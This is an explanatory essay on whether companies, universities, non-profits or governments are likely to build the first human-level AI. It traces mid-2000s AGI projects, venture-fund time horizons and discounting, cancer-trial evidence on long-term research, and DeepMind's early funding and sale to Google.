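# Which organisations are likely to build the first human-level AI: companies, academia, non-profits or governments

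## The question and who was working on it in the mid-2000s

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need creativity, common sense or social skill. Since the early 2000s, researchers, entrepreneurs and philosophers have argued over whether a company, a university, a non-profit or a government will build it first. Much of the argument is about funders, who differ in how long they can wait for a result, whether they need a profit and how much they can pay. The most patient funders are not always the richest.

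The question is which organisations are likely to build the first human-level AI, not whether a government ought to build it or would build it more safely than a company. Someone can believe that a government should go first and still think a company is more likely to.

The argument dates from when the field was tiny. In December 2004, one of the few groups openly trying to build a thinking machine asked the public for $80,000 to reach its next milestone. Anyone trying to pick the likely winner had almost no track record to go on and had to reason from the general character of companies, universities, charities and states.

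### Human-level, general and transformative AI

Whether a machine counts as human-level AI depends on the work it can take over. Its inner workings need not be human-like, and it need not do manual labour. This is still a high standard. Narrow AI, meaning AI for one task or field, can beat every living chess player and still fall far short of it.

Many people use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, as a synonym for human-level AI, though the people who popularised the phrase meant something slightly different. Peter Voss, who ran one of the small companies in the field, recalled in an interview for Intel that he, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg settled on it in 2002 while looking for a book title. In his chapter for that book, *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), Voss equated general intelligence with "the ability to learn anything". He meant a set of skills,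 not tied to any particular subject, that let a system learn about a great many subjects by its own efforts. Springer published the book in November 2006 as Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*.

By Voss's definition, a machine could know as little as an infant and still count as an AGI, provided it could learn. It would not yet be a human-level AI, because it could not do anybody's job. Conversely, thousands of narrow programs combined might in theory do nearly all existing jobs, although none of them could learn a new one.

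Goertzel himself disliked the term "human-level AI". In a talk printed early the next year, he complained that it sets the goal too low, since humans are not especially intelligent among all possible minds, and that nobody can say what "human level" means for an intelligence radically unlike ours (Goertzel, 2007). The second complaint is better, because "level" suggests a single scale, and a machine can be far ahead of people at arithmetic and far behind them at tact. Asking which tasks a machine can take over avoids most of this difficulty, but the word "virtually" is vague, so people can honestly disagree about whether a machine has reached that point.

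Transformative AI is a later term for AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it matches human abilities. A set of narrow systems could qualify by speeding up science enough, and a human-level system might transform nothing for some years if it cost a fortune to run. The choice of term can therefore change who is first. A laboratory could be the first to reach human-level AI with a single demonstration, but transformation requires running the system at scale, which favours organisations with customers, factories or armies.

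### Who pays and who controls the result

Two tests separate the four kinds of organisation: who pays for the work, and who controls what comes out of it.

Investors and customers fund a company, and its owners decide whether to sell the result, license it or keep it to themselves. University researchers live largely on grants, often from the state, and they publish their work, so control of an idea soon passes to anyone who can read the paper and copy it. Donors fund a non-profit. Its board controls the result, but must keep to the organisation's stated purpose and obey the non-distribution constraint, a legal rule against paying surplus to the people in charge. Taxes fund a government project, and officials decide who may use what it produces.

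The two tests often give different answers for real organisations. Cycorp, a Texas firm that spent decades teaching common sense to a computer, was legally a company, but its income came from sponsored research. Reed (2005), who worked there, compared its overheads with those of "other government contractors" in *Development models*. He wrote that its managers tried hard to align the sponsors' tasks with the firm's own long-term goal. Cycorp therefore leaned towards the state on the test of who paid, but was a company on the test of who steered. When the tests disagree, control is the better guide because it determines who can use the system once it works.

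The word "build" also covers several jobs that different organisations can do: funding the work, inventing the ideas, building the system and owning it. For example, Jeff Hawkins, who had made his name with the PalmPilot, set up a non-profit, the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, and hired neuroscientists to look for a theory of how the brain thinks. He then moved on to a company, Numenta, to turn the institute's theory into software, according to *Wired 15.03* (2007), and Numenta owned that software.

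Some projects involved more than one kind of organisation. In June 2005 IBM and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) began Blue Brain, a project to simulate brain tissue on a supercomputer. TechNewsWorld's *IBM, Researchers Team Up for Brain Research Project* reported that they agreed to share the rights to any resulting research. OpenCog, an open-source AGI project of 2008, began with a grant from the non-profit Singularity Institute and a donation of code and designs that Goertzel's company Novamente had produced between 2001 and 2007, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Novamente had done much of the development, but the open-source licence meant that nobody could keep the result to themselves.

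Governments in these years mostly funded research rather than doing it themselves. The BICA programme, which started in October 2005, looked to the brain for design principles for intelligent machines. Rutgers' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience* describes how a professor at the University of California, Irvine, worked on the programme with the president of a small Maryland company. In 2008, the American defence research agency DARPA awarded IBM and scientists from several universities $4.9 million for work on computers with cognitive abilities, according to Ferguson's *IBM Researchers Look to Build 'Global Brain' Computer* (2008).

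The question of who builds human-level AI first strictly concerns only one of the four jobs, but the usual arguments often concern another. For example, arguments about patience concern funders, and arguments about openness mostly concern inventors. An argument that correctly predicts who will have the decisive idea can still be wrong about who will turn it into a working machine.

### The field from 2002 to 2008

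Novamente LLC, which Goertzel founded in 2001, shows that an "AGI company" might have only a few people working on AGI. Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008) described a software firm of more than 20 people, with clients such as Northrop Grumman and the American public-health agency CDC. Goertzel (2021) later put his own team at 15 programmers and scientists. But Goertzel (2007) told his audience that the general-purpose system had been a "spare-time background project" since 2001, and that three people had only recently begun to work on it full time. He estimated that they had implemented perhaps 40 percent of the design. The rest of the staff did consulting work to fund the firm.

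Novamente's non-profit arm, the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI), appealed for $80,000, roughly one programmer's salary for a year. David Hart, who worked on AGIRI with Goertzel, posted the appeal to a mailing list on 21 December 2004. The money was to pay for a version of Novamente, due by the end of 2005, that would control a body in a simulated world, talk with other agents there and handle objects. AGIRI also wanted paid or volunteer programmers.

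AGIRI planned to use a small success to attract larger research money. Forwarding the appeal in *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, Goertzel (2004) explained that he needed such a plan because the project was too radical to win significant research funding and lacked a small group of scientists and programmers working only on it. The team seems to have missed the milestone. In the talk that appeared in 2007, a year or more after the deadline, Goertzel still described the simulated world as just getting started. Its humanoid figure walked awkwardly, and the team was teaching it to play fetch and to remember that a hidden object still exists.

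Voss's company, Adaptive AI Inc., was even smaller when it started. Voss (2002), in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, advertised for one or two full-time people in Los Angeles and warned that the pay would be mainly in shares "and satisfaction". By April 2005 the company thought its prototype was good enough to justify full-scale development. Dienes (2005), in *Job*, announced a search for a chief technical officer who would hire up to 20 or 30 engineers and scientists, a figure that describes planned hiring rather than the company's actual size. The company planned to build a general learning engine without a particular product in mind and develop products later, but commercial work eventually crowded out the general research.

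Numenta had more comfortable backing. Hawkins and his long-standing business partner Donna Dubinsky launched it in March 2005 with money from the founders, board members and close associates (Singer, 2005, *Palm/Handspring Creators Venture Into The Brain*). Dubinsky warned at the launch that commercial products might take several years, which is easier to tell investors who are friends. The firm wanted to build a computer memory system modelled on the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles conscious thought and perception. Hawkins hoped to apply it to general machine vision, language and robotics, which no existing method had solved.

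The biggest teams belonged to projects with a large patron, and their work was less directly related to human-level AI. Cycorp grew out of a mid-1980s project at MCC, an industry research consortium in Austin. Its philosophers wrote common-sense facts and rules about everyday objects in a logical language, and its programmers built software to draw conclusions from them. Reed called it the largest pure-AI effort anywhere, though he conceded that most of his readers disagreed with its assumptions. About half of the staff were programmers, and the rest included linguists, managers and specialists in writing winning proposals.

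The Blue Brain project took another route, trying to copy the brain without first understanding how it thinks. Henry Markram's group started with a column of a rat's cortex, about 10,000 neurons with 30 million connections (Graham-Rowe, 2007, *The Blue Brain Project*). The group ultimately aimed to model an entire human brain, some time after 2015. Sceptics quoted in *Growing a Brain in Switzerland* (2007), a *Spiegel* article, doubted the point of reproducing structures whose purpose nobody knew. Markram wanted above all to explain the brain and its diseases, so human-level AI would have been a by-product.

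IBM did not disclose what it charged for the supercomputer. An IBM vice-president told TechNewsWorld that a full-size machine of that type, the Blue Gene, cost $10 million to $11 million to build. The cheapest commercial version sold for $1.5 million, almost nineteen times what AGIRI was asking for.

IBM's research division also had a project, which aimed to match a three-year-old child. In *Project Joshua Blue*, Alvarado, Adams and colleagues set out to simulate a mind on a computer and let common sense evolve in it through experience of a virtual environment. Sam Adams, who led the project, told a conference in September 2007 that the only path to such a machine was the one humans had taken themselves. Bailey (2007) reported the remark in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, and by then wrote about Joshua Blue in the past tense.

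Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 to build AI. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is better known for warning about AI. Its stated purpose in tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant safe and beneficial for people. It launched a programming language for this work in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003, though Yudkowsky was still writing that year of the need for "extremely bright programmers".

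The institute had little money. *SIAI* (2011), an examination of its tax filings, found that it paid Yudkowsky through research grants from 2002 to 2005 and ended 2004 with about $32,000. The investor Peter Thiel matched other people's gifts up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–2006, and in 2007 he and two others together gave $323,000. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) carried the announcement of another matching drive, for $400,000. These sums were large for this part of the field, but they would have funded Cycorp for only a few weeks or months.

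University groups had worked on cognitive architectures for longer than any of the start-ups. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes that is supposed to underlie all thinking, so that one system can play a game, solve a puzzle or follow an instruction without a new design for each. The two best known were Soar, based at the University of Michigan, and ACT-R, from Carnegie Mellon University. Everyday work on these systems was modest and specific despite the broad ambition. The programme of the University of Michigan's *26th Soar Workshop* (2006) included talks on visual attention in a strategy game, reasoning about space and time, and interactive storytelling for training.

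| Organisation | Kind | Staff | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novamente LLC | Company | More than 20 in 2008 (Conscious Robots); three full time on general AI a year or two earlier (Goertzel) | Consulting, with a little research funding | A general intelligence at or beyond the human level |
| AGIRI | Non-profit | Volunteers and Novamente's own people | Appeal for $80,000, December 2004 (Goertzel) | The next stage of Novamente |
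| Adaptive AI Inc. | Company | Seeking one or two people in 2002 (Voss); hoping for up to 20–30 in 2005 (Dienes) | Pay mainly in shares, 2002 | A general-purpose learning engine |
| Numenta | Company | Two leaders and 12 engineers in 2007 (*Wired 15.03*) | Founders, board members and associates (Singer) | Software on the principles of the neocortex |
| Cycorp | Company | About 50 from 1999 to 2005 (Reed) | Sponsored research | A machine with common sense |
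| Singularity Institute | Non-profit | Yudkowsky; from 2004 also an executive director and an advocacy director (Timelines) | About $32,000 in hand at the end of 2004; $323,000 in large gifts in 2007 (*SIAI*) | A safe, self-improving AI |
| Joshua Blue | Company (IBM) | Four authors on the project's paper (Alvarado and colleagues) | IBM | The abilities of a three-year-old (Bailey) |
| Blue Brain | University, with IBM | 35 researchers in 2007 (*Growing a Brain in Switzerland*) | EPFL and IBM, on undisclosed terms (TechNewsWorld) | A model of a whole human brain |
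| Soar and ACT-R | University | Research groups at several universities | Research grants | One architecture for all thinking |

In this table, the groups with more staff generally had less ambitious stated goals. Cycorp and Blue Brain were well staffed, but their sponsors wanted something short of a thinking machine. Cycorp's wanted a contracted deliverable, and Blue Brain's wanted a tool for neuroscience. The groups that promised general intelligence could rarely pay more than a handful of people to pursue it, but they were still confident. Goertzel thought Novamente might achieve it in five years with enough funding, and Voss told the 2007 conference that AI would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years".

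### Why most researchers kept their distance

On 20 and 21 May 2006 AGIRI held the first workshop on artificial general intelligence, near Washington. KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006) lists speakers from universities (Stan Franklin of Memphis, Pei Wang of Temple, Nick Cassimatis of Rensselaer), IBM (Adams) and small companies such as Goertzel's. Futurists such as Yudkowsky also came. Goertzel called it probably the first large-scale collision between academic AI and what he called radical futurists, and he was struck by how small the gap between them was. He said many of the academics had "more of an interest in general intelligence and superhuman AI" than they liked to admit to their colleagues.

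Goertzel also estimated that at an AI conference with 2,000 people, at least 50 were now willing to talk about human-level general intelligence. He presented this as good news, because five years earlier the mainstream conferences had held no sessions on the subject.

The figure of 50 was an impression, not the result of a survey. The academics who surprised Goertzel had chosen to attend a workshop on AGI, so their private interest is weak evidence about the other 1,950. Their reluctance is better evidence, because if even people who travelled to such a meeting played down the subject at home, raising it must have carried a real professional risk. Inviting professors alongside people who predicted superhuman minds may have confirmed the fears of those who stayed away.

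Some distinguished researchers had a reason besides reputation for not pursuing general intelligence separately. They expected narrow AI to add up to it. In *Ben Goertzel*, Goertzel told Nason that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, and the computer designer Danny Hillis regarded intelligence as "a lot of little things" that could be solved one by one and then pieced together. On that view, a specialist in planning or speech was already working towards general intelligence. Goertzel thought this approach could not work, because he took narrow and general AI to be different kinds of problem. Neither side foresaw how the leading systems of the 2020s would be built. They came out of an apparently narrow task, predicting text, but their developers made one learning system very large instead of assembling many small parts.

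Goertzel also said that a machine that reflects on itself and adapts is harder to build in practice than a narrow program, and harder to treat mathematically than an idealised intelligence with unlimited computing power. A young researcher who needs publications therefore has good reason to work on either of those instead. None of Novamente's customers wanted to pay for such a long project. In 2004 Goertzel wrote that society, computer science and even the AI community gave this work no support, and that people would one day find this incredible. He had an interest in saying so because he was asking for money in the same message, though the size of the sum lends his claim some support.

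The enthusiasts were not well organised either. In *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, a blog post written on the workshop's second day, LaBlogga (2006) noted that most people in the area thought alone, had no common vocabulary and preferred theory to action. Contact increased afterwards. John Laird, one of the creators of Soar, sat on the panel about the field's future directions at the first full AGI conference in 2008, according to its programme (AGI Conference, *AGI-08 Conference*, 2008).

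Goertzel predicted after the workshop that AGI research would have a renaissance within 5 to 15 years, and that a single exciting announcement would make the field grow explosively. His timing was good, but the announcements came mostly from organisations founded after he made the prediction.

### Who was missing

The table includes none of the laboratories leading AI in 2026. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Google was already large and rich, but at the 2007 conference its director of research, Peter Norvig, questioned whether progress was accelerating in general. He pointed out that world economic output and life expectancy had grown at a steady pace for a century. He granted that computing had exceeded forecasts, since Google by then stored more pages than Arthur C. Clarke had imagined for a civilisation 1,500 years in the future. Because Google was a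 search company, its scale seemed to matter only for search, though an observer could have taken it as a hint about where the resources for AI would accumulate.

Shane Legg, one of the small group interested in human-level AI in 2002, helped Voss and Goertzel choose the name "artificial general intelligence" and later co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought. DeepMind and its rivals came to rely on training large neural networks, a method that university groups were developing in the mid-2000s. Those groups made few claims about human-level AI, so they did not belong on a list of people who made such claims.

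IBM did not become one of the leaders, although it looked like the obvious candidate among large companies. It had Joshua Blue, a half share in Blue Brain and, by 2008, DARPA funding for cognitive computing.

A bet on any particular organisation in the table would therefore have lost, though a bet on companies in general would have gone better. Five of the nine entries are companies or belong to one, although all of these except IBM were small firms, and the companies that later took the lead grew far larger. Governments appear only as customers and sponsors, paying for Cycorp's contracts and some of Novamente's consulting.

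## Investment horizons: how long a funder can wait

One of the main arguments against companies was about time. Human-level AI seemed decades away in the mid-2000s, and most investors want their money back sooner than that. If the argument is sound, Novamente and Adaptive AI were short of money for a reason that no sales pitch could fix, and the first human-level AI would have to come from a state, a charity or a very patient rich person. In full, the argument runs:

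Premise 1: The payoff from human-level AI is decades away.

Premise 2: Private funds must return their investors' money in about ten years.

Premise 3: Private investors discount distant payoffs so heavily that a payoff decades away is worth almost nothing to them today.

Conclusion: Private investors will not pay for human-level AI.

A funder's deadline and its discount rate can each separately rule out a long project. The deadline sets its investment horizon, the longest it can wait to get its money back or show a result. The discount rate is how much less it values money for each year of delay. A fund that must close after ten years cannot wait twenty, even if its managers value the future as highly as the present. A billionaire with no deadline may still turn down a twenty-year project because other investments pay sooner.

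### What a distant payoff is worth today

The usual formula for valuing a distant and uncertain payoff is

present value = pV/(1 + r)^T

where p is the chance of success, V is the payoff, r is the discount rate and T is the number of years until the money arrives. Take a project with a 5% chance of earning $10 billion, and suppose that the funder must pay the whole cost of $60 million at the start. Before discounting, the expected payoff is $500 million, more than eight times the cost. After discounting, it is worth the following:

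| Wait | Discounted at 30% | Discounted at 10% | Discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $135 million | $310 million | $431 million |
| 10 years | $36 million | $193 million | $372 million |
| 20 years | $2.6 million | $74 million | $277 million |

If the payoff is 20 years away, an investor who discounts at 30% should refuse, because the payoff is worth less than a twentieth of the cost. Better odds would not change this, since even a certain $10 billion in 20 years is worth only about $53 million today at that rate. A funder who discounts at 10% should accept, though the margin is small. At 3%, a rate a government might use, the margin is much larger.

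If the wait is only 5 years, the impatient investor should accept too, because the payoff is then worth about $135 million. At 30%, the investor should accept if the wait is shorter than about eight years. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on Premise 1. Goertzel thought that Novamente might get there in five years with enough funding, and an investor who believed him had no reason to refuse because of the wait. That investor would have made a profit on average if the chance of success was above about 2%. Most investors presumably did not believe him, which is a separate objection from the length of the wait.

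A rate of 30% probably exaggerates the problem because it counts some of the risk of failure twice. Venture investors demand such high returns partly because most start-ups fail, and the formula already accounts for failure by multiplying the payoff by 5%.

The payoff of $10 billion also looks small now. The Breakdown's *Investor relations is shaping the future* puts the value of OpenAI and of Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each. A 5% chance of $1 trillion in 20 years is worth about $263 million even at a 30% annual discount rate, more than four times the cost in the example. Few investors in 2005 would have believed such a forecast from a company with a handful of staff, but then their disbelief would have stopped them rather than the discounting.

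### Why a venture fund has about ten years

A venture capital fund invests in young companies. Its investors, the limited partners, commit the money at the start. Its managers, the general partners, choose the companies and must return the proceeds within a fixed period, generally ten years. *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (Barrot, 2014) traces this arrangement to a 1958 partnership that copied it from property and oil ventures. Without the deadline, limited partners could struggle to get their money back from a manager who preferred to keep it.

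The ten years begin when the fund does, so most of its investments have less time than that. A company backed in the fund's fourth year has about six years before the fund ends.

Barrot studied how the deadline affects funds' choices, using 3,435 funds that invested between 1980 and 2010. Compared with funds in their first three years, older funds chose companies that were on average 3.5 years older and had been through half a financing round more. He then looked at two kinds of investor that usually have no deadline, the venture arms of large corporations and "evergreen" funds, which reinvest their proceeds. Their choices did not change as they aged. If managers simply grew more cautious over time, these investors should have shifted too, so the deadline is the likely cause. The shift was also largest among the most experienced managers, so inexperience is unlikely to explain it.

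These results support Premise 2, but they concern differences of a few years between companies that were all attractive enough to get venture money, so they cannot show how a fund would treat a project with a 20-year wait. Barrot also found that the deadline mattered less after technology shares had done unusually well, so in a boom a fund with little time left behaves more like one with more time.

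Economists were studying the problem while the AGI start-ups were looking for money. *Start-up funding inefficiencies due to VC's Limited horizon* (2005), a working paper from the Samuel Neaman Institute in Israel, examined the conflict of interest between limited and general partners in a fund with a limited life. Any technology that was slow to develop would have faced the same difficulty as the AGI start-ups.

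### Loosemore and Rogers, November 2007

In November 2007, two members of AGIRI's mailing list argued about whether venture capitalists would ever fund AGI. Richard Loosemore, who had his own approach to building it, accepted that most venture capitalists want technology already known to be feasible. But he thought no AGI project could offer this, because nobody could build a prototype that would remove the doubt in advance. In his view, venture capitalists had to accept projects with some research unfinished or never get AGI. He thought they had taken such risks before, recalling that during the dot-com boom some businesses had started with money from people who had no clear idea whether the product could work.

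J. Andrew Rogers replied that investors were in business to make money and had no obligation to understand AGI. A venture fund has to investigate a company before investing, and its limited partners can sue if it does not. Angel investors, who are rich people investing their own money, can accept terrible odds. Rogers concluded that AGI projects would do better with angels unless their technology was exceptionally complete. He also suggested that anyone clever enough to build an AGI should first solve an easier problem in computer science, then sell the solution to pay for the AGI.

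Rogers made the stronger argument about investors. Even if Loosemore was right that AGI requires a leap of faith, that does not mean anybody will make one. Rogers also pointed out that a fund's managers might be willing to hold an investment for ten years but be unable to justify it to their limited partners.

His advice was incomplete, though. Angels can accept bad odds, but few can pay for a large laboratory year after year, so a project that succeeded with angel money would soon need a richer backer. Loosemore's position was also less hopeless than Rogers made it sound, because a single unusual venture fund would be enough to show that such investors could tolerate unfinished research.

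### Evidence from cancer trials

There have been too few AGI projects to test statistically whether private funders avoid long waits, but drug research provides much better evidence. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studied trials of cancer treatments from 1973 to 2011.

Researchers can't observe how long an abandoned project would have taken, so Budish and colleagues used patients' survival rates to predict the length of cancer drug trials. Regulators usually want proof that a drug helps patients live longer, which takes longer to get when patients would have lived for years anyway. In one pair of prostate-cancer trials, a private firm funded the trial for advanced disease, which took 3 years, and the US National Cancer Institute funded the trial for early disease, which took 18.

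The researchers divided patients with 80 types of cancer into 201 groups by cancer type and stage, and counted the trials open to each group. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials on average. At the extremes, more than 17,000 trials enrolled patients with recurrent cancers, who tend to die soon, while only about 500 tested ways to prevent cancer.

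Other possible explanations are that early cancers are scientifically harder to treat, or that demand for drugs is greater among the dying. Leukaemias and lymphomas can help test these explanations because regulators accept an early sign of success for them. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains that a white blood cell count can indicate that a drug works years before anyone can measure its effect on survival. Trials for these cancers can therefore be short even when the patients live long.

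Budish and colleagues found 112% more trials for blood cancers than for other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number of blood cancer trials did not fall as survival rose. Among patients who die quickly, for whom the early sign saves little time, blood cancers did not clearly have more trials. If blood cancers had more trials simply because they were easier to treat, they should have had more among these patients too.

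The researchers also compared public with private funders. Public funders ran 8.6% fewer trials for each 10-point rise in survival, and private funders' trials fell by a further 4.4%. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, almost all were publicly funded.

Only part of this applies to AI. The study could not separate the effect of short-termism, meaning that firms discount the future more heavily than society does, from the effect of the patent system. A patent typically lasts 20 years, and drug firms almost always file before the trials begin, so an 18-year trial leaves about two years of protected sales. An AI company that keeps its methods secret does not face this time limit. But a drug already exists when its trial starts, whereas in 2007 nobody knew what a human-level AI would look like, and this extra uncertainty should have deterred investors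 further.

The results also don't fully support the argument's conclusion, because long waits reduced private research but did not always end it. The researchers roughly estimate that each extra year of waiting cuts investment by between 7% and 23%. At those rates, ten extra years would eliminate between half and more than nine-tenths of the investment. A field that needs only one successful project could still survive that loss.

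The researchers also looked at cancer prevention, where their findings are less encouraging for private money. American regulators had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, and all six depended either on an early sign of success or on publicly funded trials. Private firms had developed none without the early sign. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent to an early sign such as a blood count is a demonstration that persuades outsiders the larger project is on course.

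### Selling before the goal is reached

The main objection to the argument is that investors do not have to wait for human-level AI, because they can sell their stake long before then. Barrot sets out the theory that, in a market without friction, a fund's deadline should not affect what it buys, because the fund can always sell an unfinished project at a fair price to someone with more time.

The theory fails when buyers know much less about a project than its insiders do. A buyer who cannot tell a promising AGI company from a hopeless one will not pay much for either. Outsiders can judge a company better as results come in, and an early investor needs those results before the fund's term ends.

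A variation on the earlier example shows how much difference a sale can make. Suppose the $60 million project has two stages. The first costs $6 million, takes four years and has a one in four chance of producing a convincing demonstration. If it succeeds, the second stage costs $54 million and has a one in five chance of earning $10 billion 16 years later. The overall odds are still 5% and the total wait 20 years.

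An investor who discounts at 30% and plans to hold the investment to the end should still refuse. In today's money, the payoff is worth $2.6 million to that investor, while the two stages cost about $11 million, allowing for the likelihood that the second never happens. But after a successful demonstration, a large company that discounts at 10% would value the payoff at about $435 million, or $381 million after paying for the second stage. The chance of selling at that price in year four is worth about $33 million to the first investor, who has to invest only $6 million.

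After the sale, somebody still has to wait the other 16 years, so the objection works only if investors can expect to find a patient buyer, or a series of buyers who each expect to find another. If they can, the conclusion could be false even if Premises 1 and 2 are both true. But the buyer will control the result instead of the start-up's early backers, so by the test of control the buyer is the one building human-level AI.

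### Legg's proposal for an AGI investment company

In 2009 Shane Legg suggested on his blog that the Singularity Institute become a kind of "AGI VC company", a parent organisation that would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones. He criticised the institute because it seemed to him to have staked everything on one centrally planned and provably correct design. Under his proposal, it would develop general ideas about safety in the background, then concentrate on making a team's design safe once that team began to make serious progress.

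Backing several teams improves the odds but does not shorten the wait. If ten teams each have an independent 5% chance, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. With a payoff of $10 billion in 20 years and a discount rate of 30%, that chance is worth only about a third of what a single team costs in the first example. Dropping the weak teams early would save a lot of money, but an ordinary venture fund would still need a buyer for its stake.

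Legg seems to have had a shorter wait in mind. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that he ended a talk in London on 31 October 2009 with a scenario for the early 2020s. This suggests a wait of about 12 years, though a scenario is not a forecast. Over that time, the original 5% chance of $10 billion is worth $21 million when discounted at 30% a year and $159 million at 10%. Even on Legg's timetable, a typical venture fund should have refused a $60 million project, while a patient company should have accepted it.

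As the parent organisation, the Singularity Institute would have been closer to the evergreen funds in Barrot's study than to a typical venture fund, because it was a charity and had no limited partners to repay. Like those funds, it could wait for results, but it had far less money.

### DeepMind, 2010 to 2014

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a former games developer who had studied neuroscience, and Mustafa Suleyman. DeepMind is a good test of the argument because Hassabis had no product in mind that might one day repay investors. He wanted to "solve intelligence", and a prominent AI researcher told him that his approach was nonsense.

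The Breakdown draws its account of the funding from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. DeepMind got early money from an angel investor, David Gammon, as Rogers would have advised. Gammon agreed to invest on condition that the founders also pitched the company to his wife and three sons at home. The family voted unanimously in favour. Hassabis later said that he could not have started without Gammon.

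In December 2010 Peter Thiel's venture fund, Founders Fund, paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind, valuing the company at about $5 million. Loosemore had been right that some venture capitalists would fund unfinished research, although they wanted a large stake in return. Mallaby explains that no other capital was available.

Thiel was also an unusual investor because he had donated to the Singularity Institute for years. *Book Review*, a blog post about Mallaby's biography, recounts that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people with such interests, where Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. A founder without those connections might have found that the argument against private investors was correct.

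By 2013 DeepMind was teaching a program to play Atari games using only the screen and the score. This was a serious experiment in learning, and investors could judge the results for themselves, since many had grown up with the games. The results gave them an early measure of progress, much as blood counts do in a leukaemia trial before survival is known.

Even so, Hassabis was trying to raise $65 million when Founders Fund withdrew a promised $10 million, and DeepMind nearly missed its payroll before he found a replacement. The fund may have withdrawn because of impatience, doubt or a limit on how much it could put into one company, so this is weak evidence about investment horizons. But it shows that a company without revenue is vulnerable when it has to raise money again every year or two.

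Google's co-founder Larry Page had asked the executive Alan Eustace to assemble a "set of teams" to work on AI, much as Legg had wanted the Singularity Institute to do. Page argued that Hassabis could either spend his career building another Google or use the existing one's resources to work on AGI. Hassabis, who was tired of fundraising, thought this "a pretty good argument". Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million, or about £400 million.

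DeepMind's early investors did very well without waiting for human-level AI. Even if later rounds had cut Founders Fund's December 2010 stake from nearly half of the company to a tenth, it would have fetched $65 million when Google bought DeepMind a little over three years later, 28 times what Founders Fund paid. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund had joined two later rounds and ended up with about 1%, which would have been worth about $6.5 million at Google's price.

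DeepMind is a well-documented exception to the claim that private investors would not pay for such projects at all, and one exception is enough to refute it. Its sale does not prove that investors could have counted on such an exit. DeepMind is famous because it succeeded, and Novamente and Adaptive AI never found a comparable buyer. The weaker claim that investors seldom pay for such projects, and drive a hard bargain when they do, fits DeepMind's early history rather well.

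The sale also gave DeepMind a funder, Google, that had no ten-year deadline. Soon afterwards DeepMind was spending $260 million a year on staff, far more than Hassabis could have raised alone. Business Insider's *Google DeepMind is winning the race to develop human-level artificial intelligence* reported that when the philosopher Nick Bostrom was asked some time after the sale who was leading, he immediately named DeepMind.

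DeepMind gave up control in exchange for Google's funding. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports, citing Mallaby, that Hassabis and Suleyman later tried to make DeepMind independent. The investor Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, without success.

By March 2026, according to Axios, DeepMind was the only major AI laboratory not pursuing a stock-market listing. Hassabis said he felt no immediate pressure to rush into advertising or other ways of making money. OpenAI, which expected to lose $14 billion that year, was already testing advertisements. A listing lets early backers sell their shares, as Google's purchase did for DeepMind's backers. But it does not give the company a patient owner, because the new shareholders can sell on any trading day. A company that keeps making losses needs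 either shareholders who still believe in the payoff or revenue before it reaches human-level AI.

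## Return on investment and the pull of interim products

Revenue looks like the obvious answer to impatient investors. A company that cannot wait twenty years for human-level AI can sell something else in the meantime and live on the proceeds. Several people in the small AGI field of the 2000s considered this or tried it, and they came to think that the product would crowd out the research. They called such a thing an interim product, meaning something a company sells to pay for its work before it reaches its long-term goal. Their argument runs:

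Premise 1: General AI earns nothing until it is nearly complete.

Premise 2: A company needs income long before then.

Premise 3: For any given task, a narrow product is always quicker and cheaper to build than a general one.

Conclusion: A company that sells something on the way will build narrow products and stop pursuing general AI.

The premises give a company good reason to build narrow products, but it could assign some staff to those while the rest continued working on general AI. The argument supports the full conclusion only if a small company cannot keep the two kinds of work separate for long.

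### Yudkowsky's warning, January 2002

Yudkowsky made that claim on a mailing list when the Singularity Institute was eighteen months old. A correspondent called Reason had asked why AI could not pay its way like other software. In his experience, five developers could spend four months and $250,000 on a program that retailed for $500,000. The first version would be a compromise, and the full design would follow over a few years. If AI was too hard for that, he suggested, its developers could sell consulting, a book or a newsletter, or license a component to other AI ventures.

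Yudkowsky (2002), in *rambling question on AI*, replied that AI was different in kind from a programming task. He worried more about a product succeeding than failing, because a successful "interim product" would become the company. A failed product wastes some months of work, but a profitable one brings customers who expect support and staff who expect wages, so every month the company has a sensible reason to put them ahead of its work on AI.

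He allowed one exception, which was that if research aimed directly at the goal happened to yield something saleable, the company could hand it to new programmers while the original team carried on. He objected to making something easy and safe the main team's job.

Yudkowsky had other reasons for not starting a company. He had half a dozen ideas for companies unrelated to AI, but he put the chance of success at no better than even because he believed 95% of start-ups fail. He also thought he might not have enough time. If he had still expected the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, in 2030, he would have been more inclined to start a company, take it public and put the money into a foundation.

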